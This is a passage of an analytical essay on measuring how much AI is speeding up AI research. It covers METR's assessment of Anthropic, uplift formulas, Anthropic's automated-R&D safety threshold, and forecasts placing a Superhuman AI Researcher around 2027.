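Each model needs to provide much less extra uplift if computing power keeps growing. With a fixed stock of chips, Greenblatt's formula implies that each model would have to make researchers another 3.5 times as productive to reach even the middle row, and 7.4 times to reach the last. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6. With that growth, an extra uplift of 1.4x per model would be enough for the middle row. So a company that keeps buying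 chips can keep accelerating for a while with fairly modest gains from AI, but those gains may not sustain the acceleration once chip purchases slow.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside group can also skip the conversion and measure how fast a company's models are improving. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

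METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The published part of the argument relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

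That interval holds only if METR analysed the scores in the right way. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. One such choice is when to start the faster period. In Anthropic's analysis of its scores up to Mythos Preview, starting it at Opus 4.5 gives a rise in the trend from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Starting it at Opus 4.6 gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, but the faster period then covers only about two months of progress.

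The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

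When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's public evidence doesn't settle which is right, so 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests.

A score that rises twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean that research is going twice as fast, since some index points may be easier to gain than others. If companies found a training method that suits benchmarks, the score would climb faster even if researchers were no more productive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

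### How much of the acceleration to credit to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also thought that other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. These views are compatible if other factors raised the pace at first and AI is now the main reason it stays high.

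We can't check how METR reached 80% because, as Cotra reports, Anthropic redacted the reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did so because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

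This arrangement is better than an unsupported claim from a company, since outsiders saw the data and could reveal that something was missing. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another group with the same data might have arrived at 50%.

METR had no control group, and it's hard to see how it could have had one, because there is only one Anthropic and it uses AI throughout. The company could bar some teams from using AI and compare how much they finished, but every team contributes to the same models, so the trial could not measure how good those models would have been without AI. METR therefore compared Anthropic with its own past. Like Holland's comparison of a room before and after someone flicks a switch, this works only if nothing else changed, and METR thinks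 something else did change.

If AI gets 80% of the credit, we can multiply the extra pace by 0.8 to find AI's part. Greenblatt's formula, run backwards, then gives the researcher uplift that would produce it:

| Anthropic's pace relative to the past | AI's part (80% of the increase) | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2x |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.7x |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.7x |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 5.4x |

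The 2.7x in the third row is close to Kwa's 2.5x, which came from entirely different data. This is mildly reassuring, although Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and METR's estimate is for October, when staff had better models.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks the uplift must be much larger. She reasons that a model's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it, and that researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.5, researcher uplift is the square of that speedup, or 4x to 9x. She raises this to perhaps 10x because researchers have already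 used up many of the easier ideas during months of faster progress.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. This is weak support for her figure, since people have overestimated their own uplift before. METR's measurement is therefore compatible with an uplift of either 2.7x or 10x. Which is right depends on whether Greenblatt's formula already covers everything that determines progress or only the search for better algorithms.

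The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's own safety threshold. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

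METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has now crossed it. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so "about 2" would have been a more informative public statement than "not yet".

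### Whether computing power will become the limit

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first step most, because a moderate improvement in models seems to have added a lot of labour.

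Computing power could limit the second step. Some economists expect extra labour to achieve little unless computing power grows just as fast. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest versions of this view, but that computing power could still become a limit later.

Under the formula with a ceiling, an uplift of 11x would double the pace of progress, much as Cotra and Anthropic's staff describe, but the pace could never exceed 2.2 times its old level without more chips. An observer in October 2026 would have seen a dramatic acceleration just before it stopped. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against such an abrupt limit, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

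Davidson also points out that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that a given amount of research effort now produces more progress than people thought. Either way, faster progress means that one has to revise one's view of at least one of the three steps.

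### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

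The two companies may really differ, since Anthropic's staff may use AI for more of their research or have better coding agents. But the gap could also be smaller than it looks. If AI made Google DeepMind's researchers 1.3 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.16, which would be hard to see in the scores of a few models.

On 29 November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This sounds like a reversal of the October report and may reflect newer models or a newer judgement, but the two could also be consistent. If progress is getting harder, AI might contribute a large share of the gains while the pace stays the same, as in the middle row of the example with successive models. His remark is about the causes of progress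 and the October report is mainly about its speed, so neither is a good substitute for an outside assessment like METR's.

### How the AI Futures Project uses these estimates

The AI Futures Project at first based its forecasts mainly on METR's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had come to think that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year instead of three.

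The project's model also estimated coding uplift at AI companies, with a median of 1.6x at the start of 2026. One of the forecasters later said the figure should have been 1.8x. Both numbers refer to parallel uplift, meaning AI was estimated to be as useful as having 1.6 or 1.8 times as many software engineers. The model takes the square root to convert this into how much faster engineers work, which turns 1.6x into 1.26x. Even if that gain applied to all of a researcher's work, Greenblatt's formula would reduce it to a 1.14x speed-up in overall AI progress. Treating 1.6x as the speed-up in AI progress would therefore overstate the increase more than fourfold, as 60% instead of 14%.

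By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to forecast from coding uplift rather than time horizon, because nobody knows which time horizon would qualify an AI as an Automated Coder. They estimated how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extrapolated that trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. They subtracted 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI contributes nothing.

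METR's assessment changed the forecasts more than any other evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given that speed-up a probability below 4%.

Their new forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. Now all of the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

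| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
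| Continuing the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

For the first method, Lifland and colleagues ran their model with many settings and kept the runs that matched METR's estimate. These runs had been unusual before November. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because this ruled out many of the runs in which progress was growing fastest.

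The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most use Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it, so an error there would move several dates in the same direction. If the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies is more accurate, AI's part falls to about 1.3x, and the first method should have kept a different, slower set of runs. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change their main conclusions.

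Forecasts that don't start from this acceleration can give much later dates. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler model, with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It predates both Mythos Preview and METR's assessment.

### How an error in uplift moves a forecast date

We can trace such an error using METR's survey of technical workers, where the median reported value gain was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. Suppose we forecast from these answers the way Lifland and colleagues forecast from coding uplift, and assume that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 10x.

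The quantity (uplift − 1) rose from 0.3 to 1.0 in a year, so it doubled every 6.9 months. It has to reach 9, which takes 3.2 more doublings, or 22 months. The other rows show what happens if people exaggerated and the true figures were lower:

| True uplift, March 2025 | True uplift, March 2026 | Doubling time | Date of 10x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2x | 6.9 months | January 2028 |
| 1.15x | 1.5x | 6.9 months | August 2028 |
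| 1.3x | 1.5x | 16.3 months | November 2031 |
| 1.15x | 2x | 4.4 months | May 2027 |

If people always report twice the true gain, the forecast is off by only one doubling time, about seven months. If they were accurate in 2025 and started exaggerating in 2026, it is off by almost four years. A survey or trial whose error changes is therefore a bigger problem for forecasters than one that is consistently wrong.

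The errors in these studies probably do change over time. METR expects trials like its own to miss more of AI's benefit as models improve, which would make uplift appear to rise more slowly than it does. Self-reports could overstate the rise if enthusiasm grows faster than real gains. The survey respondents also gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, so recall errors would distort the measured trend even if their current estimates were perfect.

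The forecast date also depends on how much uplift an Automated Coder is assumed to correspond to. If it is 20x, the first row's date moves from January to August 2028. Productivity trials can't reduce this uncertainty, because it concerns AI that doesn't exist yet.

### Evidence that does not depend on measured uplift

Forecasters have good reasons to give more weight to direct measures of AI progress, which don't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity or on the uncertain exponent. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and recommended that Anthropic also publish indicators that give earlier warning. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially well before AI could do all of the research.

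Anthropic has since released data on how much of its research is done by AI at different levels of independence. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the trend and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. This measure is closer to the milestone forecasters care about than minutes saved on a task are. But Anthropic's staff have to decide what counts as leading research, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

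Outsiders can also look for an acceleration in published results. In August 2026, Cunningham and Rush examined the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Earlier, METR had sorted the improvements in NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, into those made by people and those made by agents. Anyone can check this evidence, which is an advantage over METR's redacted assessment, but public contests may be a poor guide to a company's large training runs.

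None of these measures shows by itself why progress sped up. An index can rise faster because of AI assistance, more chips, new training methods or a better choice of benchmarks. Uplift studies are most useful for separating these causes. METR's pilot found that people improved one training script 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If similar comparisons across many research tasks found almost no gain from newer models, AI assistance would be a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's acceleration.
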